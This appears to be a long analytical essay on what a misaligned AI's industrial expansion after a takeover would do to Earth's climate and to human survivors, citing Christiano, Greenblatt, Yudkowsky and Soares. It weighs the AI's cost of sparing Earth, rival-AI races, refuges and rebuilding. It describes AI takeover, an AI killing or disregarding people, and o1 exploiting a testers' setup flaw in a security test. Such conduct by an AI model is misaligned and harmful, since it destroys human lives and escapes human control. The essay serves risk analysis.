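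Industry in low orbit would also still send some heat to Earth. Seen from an altitude of 600 kilometres, Earth fills about 30% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat down to the planet. Radiators turned edge-on to Earth would send much less. Launching would add heat as well as pollution. If every kilogram of equipment supplied 100 watts, supplying 10 petawatts would take 100 billion tons of equipment. Launching it all within a year would release 1.6 petawatts of heat on Earth, 80 times present energy use. An AI would more likely launch a small set of factories and let them grow using material from the Moon, Mercury or asteroids.

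The survivors' chances would depend heavily on when the AI moved its expansion into space. An AI in a hurry would favour equipment that quickly generates as much energy as was used to build and deploy it. Binder's ground film takes about ten days to do this, including the energy for batteries and power lines. A satellite that supplied 100 watts per kilogram would take 58 days to make up for its launch fuel alone. On those figures, the AI would cover the land first and move into space when the land ran out, by which time the survivors would have lost their last fields. At 1,000 watts per kilogram, however, a satellite would make up for its launch fuel in only six days, and collectors in space get about seven times as much light per square metre as a sunny site on the ground. An AI that solved the engineering problems early might do most of its expanding in space while Earth was still habitable.

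Moving the expansion into space late would stop the harm to Earth from getting worse but would not undo it. If all new growth went into space once industry on Earth had reached 10 petawatts, the industry on Earth would keep running for as long as it was useful to the AI. After the AI's total industry had doubled twenty more times, the part on Earth would be about a millionth of it. The AI might then abandon that part, but it would have no reason to clean up.

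The AI might also come back to take Earth apart, which Redwood Research lists among the ways that expansion could kill people. Lifting all of Earth's mass out of its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in seven or eight days. Heat would make the work take far longer than that, as it would on Mercury. But the abundance of material elsewhere would protect Earth only until the AI had a use for Earth's material too.

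### What sparing Earth would cost

Paul Christiano thinks an AI would give up very little by keeping Earth habitable, so it wouldn't have to care deeply about people to do it. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. He agrees that building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and considers this a likelier danger than a swarm blocking the Sun. But he guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

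Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, gives similar figures. Neither he nor Christiano shows the calculation, but it is short. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe launched today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is

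3 × 1/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 5.5 billion. A delay of a month costs one part in 66 billion. There are roughly four billion large galaxies within reach, so a year's delay loses about one galaxy.

The delay would depend on how much the AI held back. Suppose it kept its industry on Earth to one petawatt instead of ten and built the rest in space. Its industry in space would start from a base a tenth the size and need 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for dismantling Mercury imply a doubling time of six or seven months, so the delay would be a little under two years. Greenblatt guesses that sparing Earth would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. Even with a three-year delay, the AI would lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

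An AI would give up less to keep people alive than to keep Earth habitable. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it could easily build shelters, slow down while it gathered people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would take less than a year, and probably less than a month. Storing people as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, equivalent to a two-day delay.

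Shelters would need only a trivial share of the industry's energy at that stage. Growing food under lamps takes about 8,000 watts per person, so feeding eight billion people this way would take 64 terawatts, or 0.6% of a 10-petawatt industry. The people inside would depend on the AI for all their food and air.

### Why an AI might refuse even a small price

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the popular argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy elsewhere. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a Dyson swarm would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand over the money.

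The comparison with Arnault is fair but limited, and Yudkowsky says himself that he is refuting only the argument from size. A sacrifice being small is a reason to make it only for someone who wants the result. Arnault's wealth would matter if he had even a faint wish to give the money away. Sunlight is also the smallest sacrifice the AI would have to make. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take up about 10⁻³⁰ of the AI's resources, counting all the stars in reach, while a month's delay would lose it more than a billion billion times as much.

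Economic arguments for trade don't guarantee that people could trade their labor for the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns need 26 and 50 hours of work on their own, but only 25 and 45 if each concentrates on what it does comparatively well and they trade. Ricardo's argument assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses ended up in glue factories when cars replaced them, and the argument doesn't show that a human worker produces more than the land he lives on could produce without him.

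A rough estimate for land supports the same conclusion. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Covered with Binder's film, that much land would supply 80 kilowatts, enough to run 800 robots at 100 watts each. A survivor would have to be worth more to the AI than those 800 robots to keep the land by trading.

Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting an AI to want all the sunlight, instead of settling for a few gigawatts, is commercial. If a company's AI left for the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another AI. Customers pay for systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks training for hard problems also produces persistence. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a mistake in how the testers had set up their computers,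 used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer.

Yudkowsky's o1 example is weaker than he suggests. o1 persisted towards its goal but stopped once it had the answer, and a persistent AI with a modest goal might stop too. He has two better arguments for expecting expansion to continue. An AI with many separate wants would keep expanding if more energy always helped to satisfy even one of them. And an AI content with a good-enough result might get it by building another AI that keeps trying to improve on that result.

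Greenblatt says an AI might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because it dislikes change, but he doesn't think this would help much. If several AI systems held power and only some wanted to expand, those would do so unless the others stopped them.

### How much slight concern would achieve

Greenblatt and his critics mostly disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people even slightly. He originally estimated about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that something would stop a small reason from being enough. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small reason exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand, he estimated a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

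In a later comment on Redwood Research's notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of all people to perhaps 35%, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to perhaps 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, his overall estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover would rise from about a quarter to nearly a third.

In the same comment, he says he thinks there is about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and about a 75% chance that others would reward them for doing so. For example, an AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, bargaining without any contact by predicting what distant civilizations would do for AIs that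 treat their creators well.

If the two chances were independent, both would fail about 16% of the time. Greenblatt accepts that they aren't, because both would be more likely in a universe where kindness is common. With the strongest possible link, both would fail 25% of the time. On his assumptions, the chance that both fail could be even higher, because the 75% applies only to AIs that take such bargains seriously.

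Trade with aliens also wouldn't necessarily save Earth. A buyer might want a frozen copy of humanity or a well-kept zoo, and one critic points out that stored copies would let the AI sell to more kinds of buyer. The aliens would arrive long after the oceans had warmed. Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them, but he doesn't count this as survival, and it wouldn't protect the climate.

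He and Yudkowsky also doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would survive in a useful form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up a weak preference for free people getting what they want. They argue that its other preferences would distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might edit out parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them too. It might store everyone digitally to save matter, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

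These examples would leave Earth in very different states. An AI that kept everyone on a computer wouldn't need air or soil. One that loved nematodes would have to preserve living soil, and people might benefit by accident. If an AI's slight concern covered whales and forests as well as people, it would have to limit the heat, not just provide shelters. The AI would have to give up more to do that, as one of Greenblatt's readers objects, so a slight concern would be less likely to be enough. But if the AI did limit the heat, survivors would have a much better planet.

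Another objection is that an AI might slightly prefer a living Earth and still choose the galaxy it would lose by waiting a year to spare it, since a galaxy has a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means the AI sets aside a small share of whatever it has. He thinks this kind of caring is natural, because few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an empty galaxy.

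Human behaviour partly supports Christiano, who notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting species they never see or honouring gods they don't believe in. But natural selection shaped people in small groups whose members depended on one another, and nobody knows whether training would give an AI similar habits. One reader of the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Soares thinks making an AI care slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

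Even an AI that cared slightly might never act on that concern. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. An AI running a vast industry might be better at carrying them out, but he doesn't rule out that it would never get around to it.

### Impatience and competition

An AI would lose so little from a month's delay only if it valued distant galaxies as much as nearby factories and had no rivals. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, it would lose about 0.08% of its prospects in a month, more than 50 million times as much as an AI that didn't discount the future. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for people stops being enough to make an AI wait when a month's delay would sacrifice much more than a millionth of its prospects. An AI would pass that point with a discount rate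 of about 0.001% a year, which is very patient by human standards. He adds that impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people instead.

An AI loses much more by pausing its expansion if it has competitors. If two AIs were doubling their industry every year and one paused for a month, it would end up with about 6% less industry than its rival. If it paused for a year, it would have half as much, which could decide a war.

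| Delay | Loss to a patient AI with no rival | Loss to an AI that discounts by 1% a year | How far it falls behind a rival that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 2 trillion | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| One month | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.08% | 6% |
| One year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 1% | 50% |
| Three years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 3% | 88% |

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days can greatly affect which AI ends up with the resources, even though it doesn't change the total they will eventually own. Soares expects little fighting over resources because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. Rivals might also agree to slow down together or divide up the solar system. That would remove the pressure to hurry, but as one of Soares's readers points out, they could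 do this without considering humanity.

An AI might also see survivors as potential competitors. Soares warns that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using few of its resources. If the guards used 1,000 watts per person, watching eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, less than a tenth of a per cent of the power used by a 10-petawatt industry. An AI that already wanted people alive could easily spare this power, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

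### Whether people would fight back

One critic of Greenblatt's estimates thinks people would resist desperately if they saw industry heating the oceans towards boiling point. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. In the critic's view, billions would die as a by-product while others survived only if the AI cared enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to avoid causing those deaths later.

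The critic therefore expects that either relatively few people would die or nearly everyone would. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Societies can also hold together under strain until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh galaxies against human lives, because today's systems often misbehave in confused or erratic ways.

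Resistance matters most during the takeover. Afterwards, people could do little. They would also have little warning, because most of the heat arrives late and the oceans absorb part of it. By the time survivors were desperate enough to attack, the AI's industry might be several hundred times larger than at the takeover. The AI could ignore them or kill only those who came near, like the protesters in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

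Physics gives a better reason to expect extreme outcomes. At about 100 times present energy use, waste heat would start to cause deadly humid heat in the worst places, and at about 1,000 times it would make nearly the whole planet unlivable. Those two levels are 3.3 doublings apart, while growing from present energy use to a complete Dyson swarm would take about 44 doublings. If the expansion were equally likely to end after any doubling, the chance of it ending between the two levels would be less than one in ten.

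But the expansion wouldn't be equally likely to stop at every level, because the practical limits on industry lie in or near that range. Solar film would cover all the available land at about 300 times present energy use, and heat would cause problems for machines at around 1,000 times. Both limits would push new growth into space. An AI might therefore hold its industry on Earth at a level that killed most people but left some alive near the poles or on high ground. The critic's all-or-nothing prediction is more convincing for an AI that kills people deliberately than for one that stops growing on Earth for its own convenience.

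### Which disagreements are about physics

Christiano, Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that an AI with no concern for people would probably destroy their habitat, and none of them argues that sparing it would take a large share of the AI's resources. Soares and his colleagues expect AI to develop much faster than Christiano does. Christiano thinks their views therefore imply that sparing the habitat would delay the AI's expansion by hours or days instead of a month, in which case the AI would lose even less by sparing people.

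Better measurements would hardly change the decision of a patient AI with no rivals, because it would lose only one part in 550 million of the reachable universe even if sparing Earth delayed it by ten years. Estimates of its motives vary far more. They put the chance that it would have even slight concern anywhere from 10% to 85%, and climate models and engineering studies cannot narrow that range.

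Physics matters much more when an AI is racing a rival. An AI that could protect Earth from its waste heat by devoting a day or two of output to a sunshade might do so without losing its lead, whereas one that had to pause for a year would fall to half its rival's size. The practicalities of launch, cooling and factories in space could then determine whether an AI with a weak preference for people acted on that preference. They could also determine how a completely indifferent AI treated Earth, since the survivors would benefit if building in space came to require fewer resources than building over their fields.

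## What survivors could live on and rebuild at each stage

If the AI didn't spare Earth, survivors would have to live on whatever its industry hadn't yet taken or spoiled. People who farm by hand could do that for much longer than townspeople, because they need little besides soil, rain and wood, while towns also need metal and power that the AI's industry would also need.

### Land, water, fuel and metal

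A person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, which averages 120 watts. Farmers with no tractors or artificial fertilizer harvest perhaps a ton of grain per hectare. They keep about a fifth of it as seed and rest a third of their land each year, so feeding one person takes roughly half a hectare. The crops on that land need around 1,500 tons of water in a growing season, nearly all of it from rain. Drinking and basic washing take about 20 litres a day. Each person also burns about a ton of firewood a year, which averages 500 watts, and a third of a hectare of woodland can regrow that much wood. A household needs perhaps 50 kilograms of iron tools, and scrap could supply those for many generations.

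If feeding one person takes half a hectare, today's cropland would feed about three billion people, and 1% of it would feed about 30 million. An AI could therefore take nearly all the world's farmland and starve billions without causing extinction.

Industry needs much more. In the 1850s people in England and Wales used about 3,000 watts each, mostly from coal, and Britain smelted around 100 kilograms of iron per person a year. A town of 10,000 living at that level would need 30 megawatts. Supplying that with firewood would take 200 square kilometres of woodland, in addition to 50 square kilometres of fields. One medium-sized dam could supply as much, so survivors beside a fast river would have a large advantage, particularly if it already had a dam with working turbines. Melting scrap instead of smelting ore would also save a lot of fuel.

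| Needs per person | Farming village | Small industrial town | Shelter with crops under lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.5 hectares of fields, 0.3 of woodland | 0.5 hectares of fields, plus 2 of woodland if there is no coal or river | 30 to 250 square metres of growing space |
| Power | 500 W, from wood | 3,000 W | About 8,000 W for food, plus cooling and pumps |
| Metal | About 10 kilograms of tools | Up to 100 kilograms a year | Lamps, pumps, pipes and a stock of spare parts |

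### The record of sealed habitats

The best-documented attempt to live without the outside world is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that the crew grew about 80% of their food on 2,000 square metres, or 250 square metres each. A hand farmer outdoors needs about 16 times as much land to grow the same amount. The crew needed less land because they harvested each plot three or four times a year, returned their waste to the soil and kept the temperature between 19 and 30 °C. Food took up 45% of their working time.

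They still went hungry on a diet that averaged 2,200 kilocalories a day. Crew members lost 10 to 20% of their weight, mostly in the first six months. Microscopic mites attacked the potatoes, beans and peppers. The crew released six kinds of predatory mite, but the predators never maintained their numbers. Linda Leigh, the crew's botanist, recalled that some people deliberately served uneven portions to see who would take the biggest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*.

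The other problem was low light, because the glass and frame blocked more than half of the sunlight and both winters were unusually cloudy. Of three wheat crops, the one that received the most light got about two and a half times as much per day as the one that received the least, and it yielded six times as much grain. Temperature and disease also affected the wheat, but the comparison suggests that dimming by a Dyson swarm could reduce grain yields more than the greenhouse growers' rule predicts.

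*Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) describes the machinery that kept the crew alive. The basement held 120 pumps, 50 air handlers and several miles of wires and pipes. If the cooling had failed on a summer day, the temperature inside could have passed 60 °C within hours. Maintenance and repairs took only about 30 hours of work a week, but the crew had a well-equipped workshop and enough spare parts to rebuild pumps up to four times. Survivors would have to make or salvage such parts.

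Oxygen also fell from 20.9% to about 14% in 16 months, which the designers hadn't expected, and the managers had to add more. Respiration had turned the missing oxygen into carbon dioxide, and bare concrete had absorbed most of that gas, which hid the cause. A second crew, of seven people, grew all their own food for six months before new owners ended the experiment. In a more recent trial in Beijing, crews of four grew all the plants they ate on 120 square metres under lamps for a year. The lamps must have used roughly 5,000 watts per person.

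These experiments show that a small group can feed itself in a sealed building for a year or two if an industrial society supplies the building, the power and the parts. None tested whether the people inside could replace what wore out.

### Mountains, high latitudes and tunnels

Most survivors would mainly need somewhere cooler. They wouldn't need a sealed building, because the air outside would stay breathable at every stage of waste heat that people could survive.

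Air cools by about 6 °C for every kilometre of height, so moving 2 kilometres higher would offset 12 °C of warming. Only about a tenth of the world's land is that high, and much of it is ice or bare rock. High latitudes offer more room. A place that now averages 0 °C might average between 12 and 18 °C after the planet had warmed by 12 °C, roughly the range from Paris to Athens. But newly thawed ground often turns to bog, and its soil is usually thin and acid. Winters there would also be long and dark, even if they were no longer cold.

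The safety of these places would depend on how the AI got its power. If it used fusion or fission, it would favor the same cold regions as the survivors, because cold air and seawater carry heat away from chips and turbines more easily. If it used ground solar power, high latitudes would be among the last places it would build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder's post on solar film, estimates that long power lines greatly increase the energy needed to build a solar power system. Weak sunlight also means the system takes longer to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Cloudy, remote coasts such as southern Chile or the Faroe Islands would therefore be poor sites for panels, but people could still grow potatoes and keep sheep there.

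Temperature changes slowly underground. If the surface suddenly became hotter, rock 50 metres down would warm by only about 5% of the surface increase after ten years and a quarter of it after thirty. A deep cave or mine could stay near its old temperature throughout a rapid expansion.

The people inside would still have to get rid of heat. Each person gives off about 100 watts and needs around 3 litres of fresh air a second to keep carbon dioxide at a safe level. If the outside air were saturated with moisture at 40 °C, cooling and drying it to 25 °C would release another 300 watts per person. A tunnel 4 metres wide, with walls that start at 15 °C and are allowed to warm to 25 °C, can still absorb about 60 watts per metre of length after ten years. About seven metres of tunnel per person would therefore be enough to absorb the combined 400 watts, as long as something kept the air moving.

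Food is much harder to provide underground than cool air. People could shelter in a tunnel through deadly afternoons and farm outside at night. If the heat killed the crops too, they would need enough electricity to grow food under lamps or with bacteria. Otherwise, they would survive only until their stored food ran out.

### Conditions at each stage

The table compares ground solar power with power that adds heat, such as fusion. For heat-adding power, the lower temperatures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula, and the higher ones include the feedbacks in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model. The solar figures are rougher and assume that panels replace ground about as reflective as farmland.

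Solar film supplies 40 watts per square metre. For factories running on fusion or fission, the table allows one square metre of land for every 300 watts they use. A steelworks that makes five million tons a year on a 10-square-kilometre site uses about 300 watts per square metre. The last column is a judgement about what the land and climate would allow if the AI left people alone. The table leaves out pollution, carbon dioxide and dimming.

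| Energy use, compared with today | Power source | Eventual warming | Land left | Likely refuges | Most that people there could rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ground solar | About 0.1 °C | 97% | Almost anywhere away from panels and smelters | Towns with water power, electric light and machine shops |
| 10 times | Heat-adding | 0.1 to 0.3 °C | Over 99% | Almost anywhere away from smelters | The same |
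| 100 times | Ground solar | 0.6 to 1.4 °C | 67% | Cloudy coasts, northern forests, steep country | Villages with forges, and a few small towns on rivers |
| 100 times | Heat-adding | 1.2 to 3 °C | 95% | Temperate regions and tropical highlands | Small industrial towns |
| 300 times | Ground solar | 2 to 4 °C | Almost none | Cliffs, small islands, caves, boats | Bands living by fishing and scavenging |
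| 300 times | Heat-adding | 3.5 to 8.5 °C | 87% | High latitudes, and mountains above 2,000 metres | Villages with forges |
| 1,000 times | Ground solar | Uncertain | None, and no open sea | None | Nothing |
| 1,000 times | Heat-adding | 11 to 35 °C | 55% | Polar land if the lower figure is right, otherwise deep shelters | A few villages, or shelters running on salvaged power |
| 4,000 times | Heat-adding | From 39 °C to a runaway greenhouse | None | Deep shelters, for as long as their cooling lasts | Nothing |

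Ground solar power couldn't reach 4,000 times present energy use. Even 1,000 times would require covering all the land and sea with solar film that was as productive everywhere as at a sunny site. Real panels would also leave gaps on cliffs and ice, which is why the table lists a few refuges at 300 times. At 100 times, farmers would care most about which third of the land the AI had taken. If it took cropland first, they would have lost all of it by then.

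The table shows the temperatures the planet would eventually reach if industry stayed at each level. During rapid growth, the oceans would delay the warming. If industry doubled every year, the upper-ocean model used earlier for waste heat gives about 0.5 °C of warming when industry reaches 100 times present energy use, 1.5 °C at 300 times and 5 °C at 1,000 times. Land would warm more, but people in cool regions could still be farming when a fusion-powered industry reached 300 times. If industry ran on ground-based solar power instead, they would have lost their fields by then, because panels take up land as soon as robots lay them.

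### Rebuilding against the clock

If industry doubled about once a year, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, it would take 1.5 to 3.5 years to move from one stage in the table to the next. With the faster doubling times in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, each interval would be one-third to two-thirds as long.

Survivors could rebuild very little in such intervals. A new settlement can bring in a harvest within a year if it has seed. An apple tree takes about five years to bear well, and a newly planted wood takes ten or more to yield much fuel. Training a child to replace a skilled adult takes 15 to 20 years, but industry would grow from 10 times present energy use to 4,000 times in about eight years.

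Industrial towns also need enough people to specialise. A settlement of 10,000 growing by 3% a year, which is fast for a human population, would take about 155 years to reach a million. Even with foreign aid, trade and a workforce that already knew how to run factories, Japan took roughly ten years after 1945 to regain its pre-war output per person. Britain took 170 years to get from its first practical steam engine to its first public power station. Survivors would have books and scrap and could avoid many earlier mistakes, but decades is still an optimistic estimate for building anything beyond workshops and a few small power plants.

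During a fast expansion, survivors would therefore do better to move than to build. A forge at a site that will be too hot in four years is less useful than seed, tools and animals they can take north. They would also need to know which way the AI was expanding, but without satellites or telephones they might have to walk to a region to find out that it was full of machines.

If industry doubled every 30 years instead, its energy use would take a century to grow from 10 to 100 times the present level, and the later stages would last about 50 or 60 years each. People could then build a town, live in it for two generations and leave in an orderly way.

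Survivors would do best if industry on Earth levelled off early, perhaps because the AI moved its growth into space. If it levelled off at 10 times present energy use, they could keep nearly all the land and a climate similar to today's. If 100 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 440 years. They would have time to relearn trades, even if some attempts failed.

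Even if the industry levelled off later, the Earth would keep warming for years. Suppose a fusion-powered industry doubled every year and then stopped growing at 300 times present energy use. The sea surface would have warmed by about 1.5 °C when growth ended, and would then warm by up to 7 °C more, most of it within 15 years. Survivors who settled where the climate was pleasant when growth ended might have to leave before their children grew up.

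### Wildlife among people

Survivors would be the first people to live among machines that disregarded them, but wild animals have long been in a similar position among people, who have mostly disregarded them. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s all wild mammals together weighed about 200 million tons, roughly as much as people and their livestock. People and livestock now weigh about 1,100 million tons. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes* puts wild mammals at 60 million tons, which is about 5% of all mammal weight, down from half, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports. The decline began long before there were factories, and Our World in Data puts it at roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years.

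Far fewer species have disappeared than one might expect from these figures. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their total weight since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out. If the human population fell by the same 70%, about 2.4 billion people would be left. The comparison is loose, but it fits the farmland calculation, where losing most of the land kills most people but leaves many alive.

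An AI's industry would leave no food for survivors to scavenge, but they could use its materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* lists 110 kilograms of steel staples per hectare of Binder's solar film, enough for the tools of two households. A stolen piece of film 10 metres square would supply an average of 4 kilowatts for up to a year, more than one and a half times the average person's total energy use today. Survivors would need an electrician to use it safely.

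If a Dyson swarm dimmed the sunlight reaching Earth, survivors might gather around the warm outflows from the AI's industrial plant, and freeze when the AI moved the plant. Florida's manatees face a similar danger. More than half of them spend cold winter days in the warm water that power stations discharge, and those that depend on a station may die of cold when it closes.

The zone around the Chernobyl reactor is a more hopeful example. After the accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved people out of an area that now covers more than 4,000 square kilometres in Ukraine and Belarus. Surveys of the Belarusian side have found about as many elk, deer and boar as in clean nature reserves nearby, and seven times as many wolves. The radiation harms individual animals, but it has affected their populations less than the absence of farming, forestry and hunting has. Survivors might similarly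 do well on land that was no use to machines. Steep slopes, bad weather and distance from factories would be better signs of such land than contamination, since most pollutants harm people more than machines.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff uses this kind of history to estimate what usually happens to other species when a much more capable one appears, and adjusts the estimates to cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives. His estimates of the share of species lost range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. His estimates of the share of resources the newcomer takes range from almost nothing to 50%, with an average of 6%. The geometric means, which give less weight to the few large values, are 0.5% for species lost and 0.01% for resources taken.

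The averages are low mainly because Freitas-Groff counts apes and monkeys alongside humans. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread around the world, as did 67% of the genera (groups of related species). He divides such figures by eight, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other clever species. That makes sense for estimating whether a new intelligence will take over at all, but after a takeover only the human figures are relevant. Adult humans are also heavy enough to count as very large animals under most definitions, and they breed slowly, as many of the lost species did.

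He gives reasons to doubt the comparison even then. People drove many animals to extinction through hunting and disease, and an AI might not hunt people or spread disease among them. But intelligence may matter in absolute terms as well as relative ones, so the gap between people and a self-improving AI could be wider than any gap between animals. He leans towards thinking his figures are too low, though they could be too high because people have a chance to design the AI.

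The analogy has a more serious flaw for survivors, because people need air, fresh water, soil and a mild climate, which gave them a strong interest in keeping the planet fit for mammals that an AI wouldn't share. People have also never expanded this fast. Their energy use has doubled about every 30 years, which has given coyotes and foxes many generations to adjust, and the waste heat from it is still negligible. Many people also like animals and set up reserves for them, which an indifferent AI wouldn't do. Governments stopped most commercial whaling in the 1980s, and the weight of marine mammals has risen a little in recent decades.

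Unlike animals, survivors could work out why the weather was changing, store food for years and teach one another to salvage metal. These abilities would help them, but could also make them a nuisance or a threat to the AI in ways that animals are not.

### When survivors stop being ignorable

A small settlement would be safe only while the AI had no use for its land. Half a hectare, enough to feed one person, would supply 200 kilowatts if covered with solar film. A robot that drew one kilowatt for a whole day to evict the farmer would use as much energy as the new film produced in about seven minutes. A farm's small size would therefore not protect it once the film reached its valley, though the AI would gain nothing from going there before then.

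Population growth would make a clash more likely even if the AI stopped expanding. A billion people farming by hand would need about 5 million square kilometres of fields. Covered in solar film, the same land would supply 200 terawatts, 10 times the world's present energy use. An AI whose industry had stopped growing at that level might ignore a few million people indefinitely, but a billion would occupy enough land to double its power supply.

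Survivors and the AI would compete for metals sooner. A blacksmith who melted down old railings would go unnoticed, but a town of 10,000 with wiring and motors might hold 1,000 tons of copper. Binder's solar power system needs about 0.9 grams of copper per watt, so that would be enough for 1.1 gigawatts of new power. At 50 or 100 times present energy use, when the AI would be running short of good ore, the town would look like a rich deposit. Survivors who dismantled live solar fields would attract attention even earlier. Taking the converter from one hectare would cut off 400 kilowatts, and even if the AI ignored the first theft, repeated thefts would give it a reason to prevent more.

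People have treated animals in much the same way, depending on how much damage an animal did and how easily they could get rid of it. Europeans and Americans exterminated wolves over most of their range because wolves ate livestock, but tolerated foxes, which mostly took chickens.

Survivors would also be limited to technology the AI would tolerate. They could use lathes to make guns and radios to coordinate attacks across a continent. If they ever learned to make computer chips again, they could in time build another AI, which a cautious AI would be unlikely to allow. Even with plenty of spare land and metal, survivors might be able to safely rebuild much less than the stage table allows. They might keep water mills, iron tools, printing, vaccines and electric light for a long time. Power grids, large mines and rockets would take resources the AI wanted or give survivors abilities it could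 fear.

Some communities might see this and choose to stay poor, keeping their furnaces small and their fields scattered. That rule would be hard to keep for centuries, because a village that broke it would have better tools and more food than its neighbours, at least for a while, and the neighbours could not know how much the AI would tolerate until it acted.

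## How Earth would recover if the expansion stopped

How soon survivors in a refuge could live outside it again would depend on how the expansion ended and what had caused the warming. Balbi and Lingam expect that a growing technological species will die out, stop growing or move much of its activity off its planet. An AI's industry could also break down, level off or move into space.

### Three endings

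Survivors would gain least if the industry levelled off. It would stop taking new land, but its machines would give off as much heat as before, its panels would stay on the fields, and its factories would have to keep replacing the panels that wore out. The planet's temperature would also be slow to stabilise. *Beyond Forcing Scenarios* (2019) predicts the climate over 2,000 years, with carbon dioxide rising for the first 70 and then staying level. At the end, the ocean is still absorbing heat at about 50 terawatts, two and a half times humanity's present energy use, although some of that may be an error in the model's energy budget.

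If the AI left for space, the heat, smoke and digging would end as its industrial plants shut down. Dead satellites in low orbits would keep falling for years, and a swarm near the Sun would still block light. A sunshade between Earth and the Sun would drift out of place within months if nothing steered it. Losing the shade would do little harm if it had only been offsetting waste heat, which would have ended too. If it had been offsetting warming from carbon dioxide, much of that warming would arrive within a decade. If a swarm had already frozen the oceans, they would stay frozen for millions of years, until volcanoes had added enough carbon dioxide to the air to thaw them.

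A breakdown would stop nearly everything at once, including maintenance. Fission reactor fuel needs cooling for years after shutdown, and some of the pools that hold it could boil dry within weeks. Dams that hold back mine waste would fail over the following decades. Survivors would be safer upwind and upstream of the ruins at first, though a breakdown would also leave them the most to salvage. They also couldn't be sure that the breakdown was permanent. If a millionth of the industry still worked and doubled every year, it would be back to its old size in 20 years.

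### How the heat would leave

Once the machines stopped, Earth would radiate their heat into space. The air stores so little heat that on its own it would cool within weeks, but the ocean would keep warming it. The top 100 metres of the ocean would take years to cool, and the deep ocean would take centuries.

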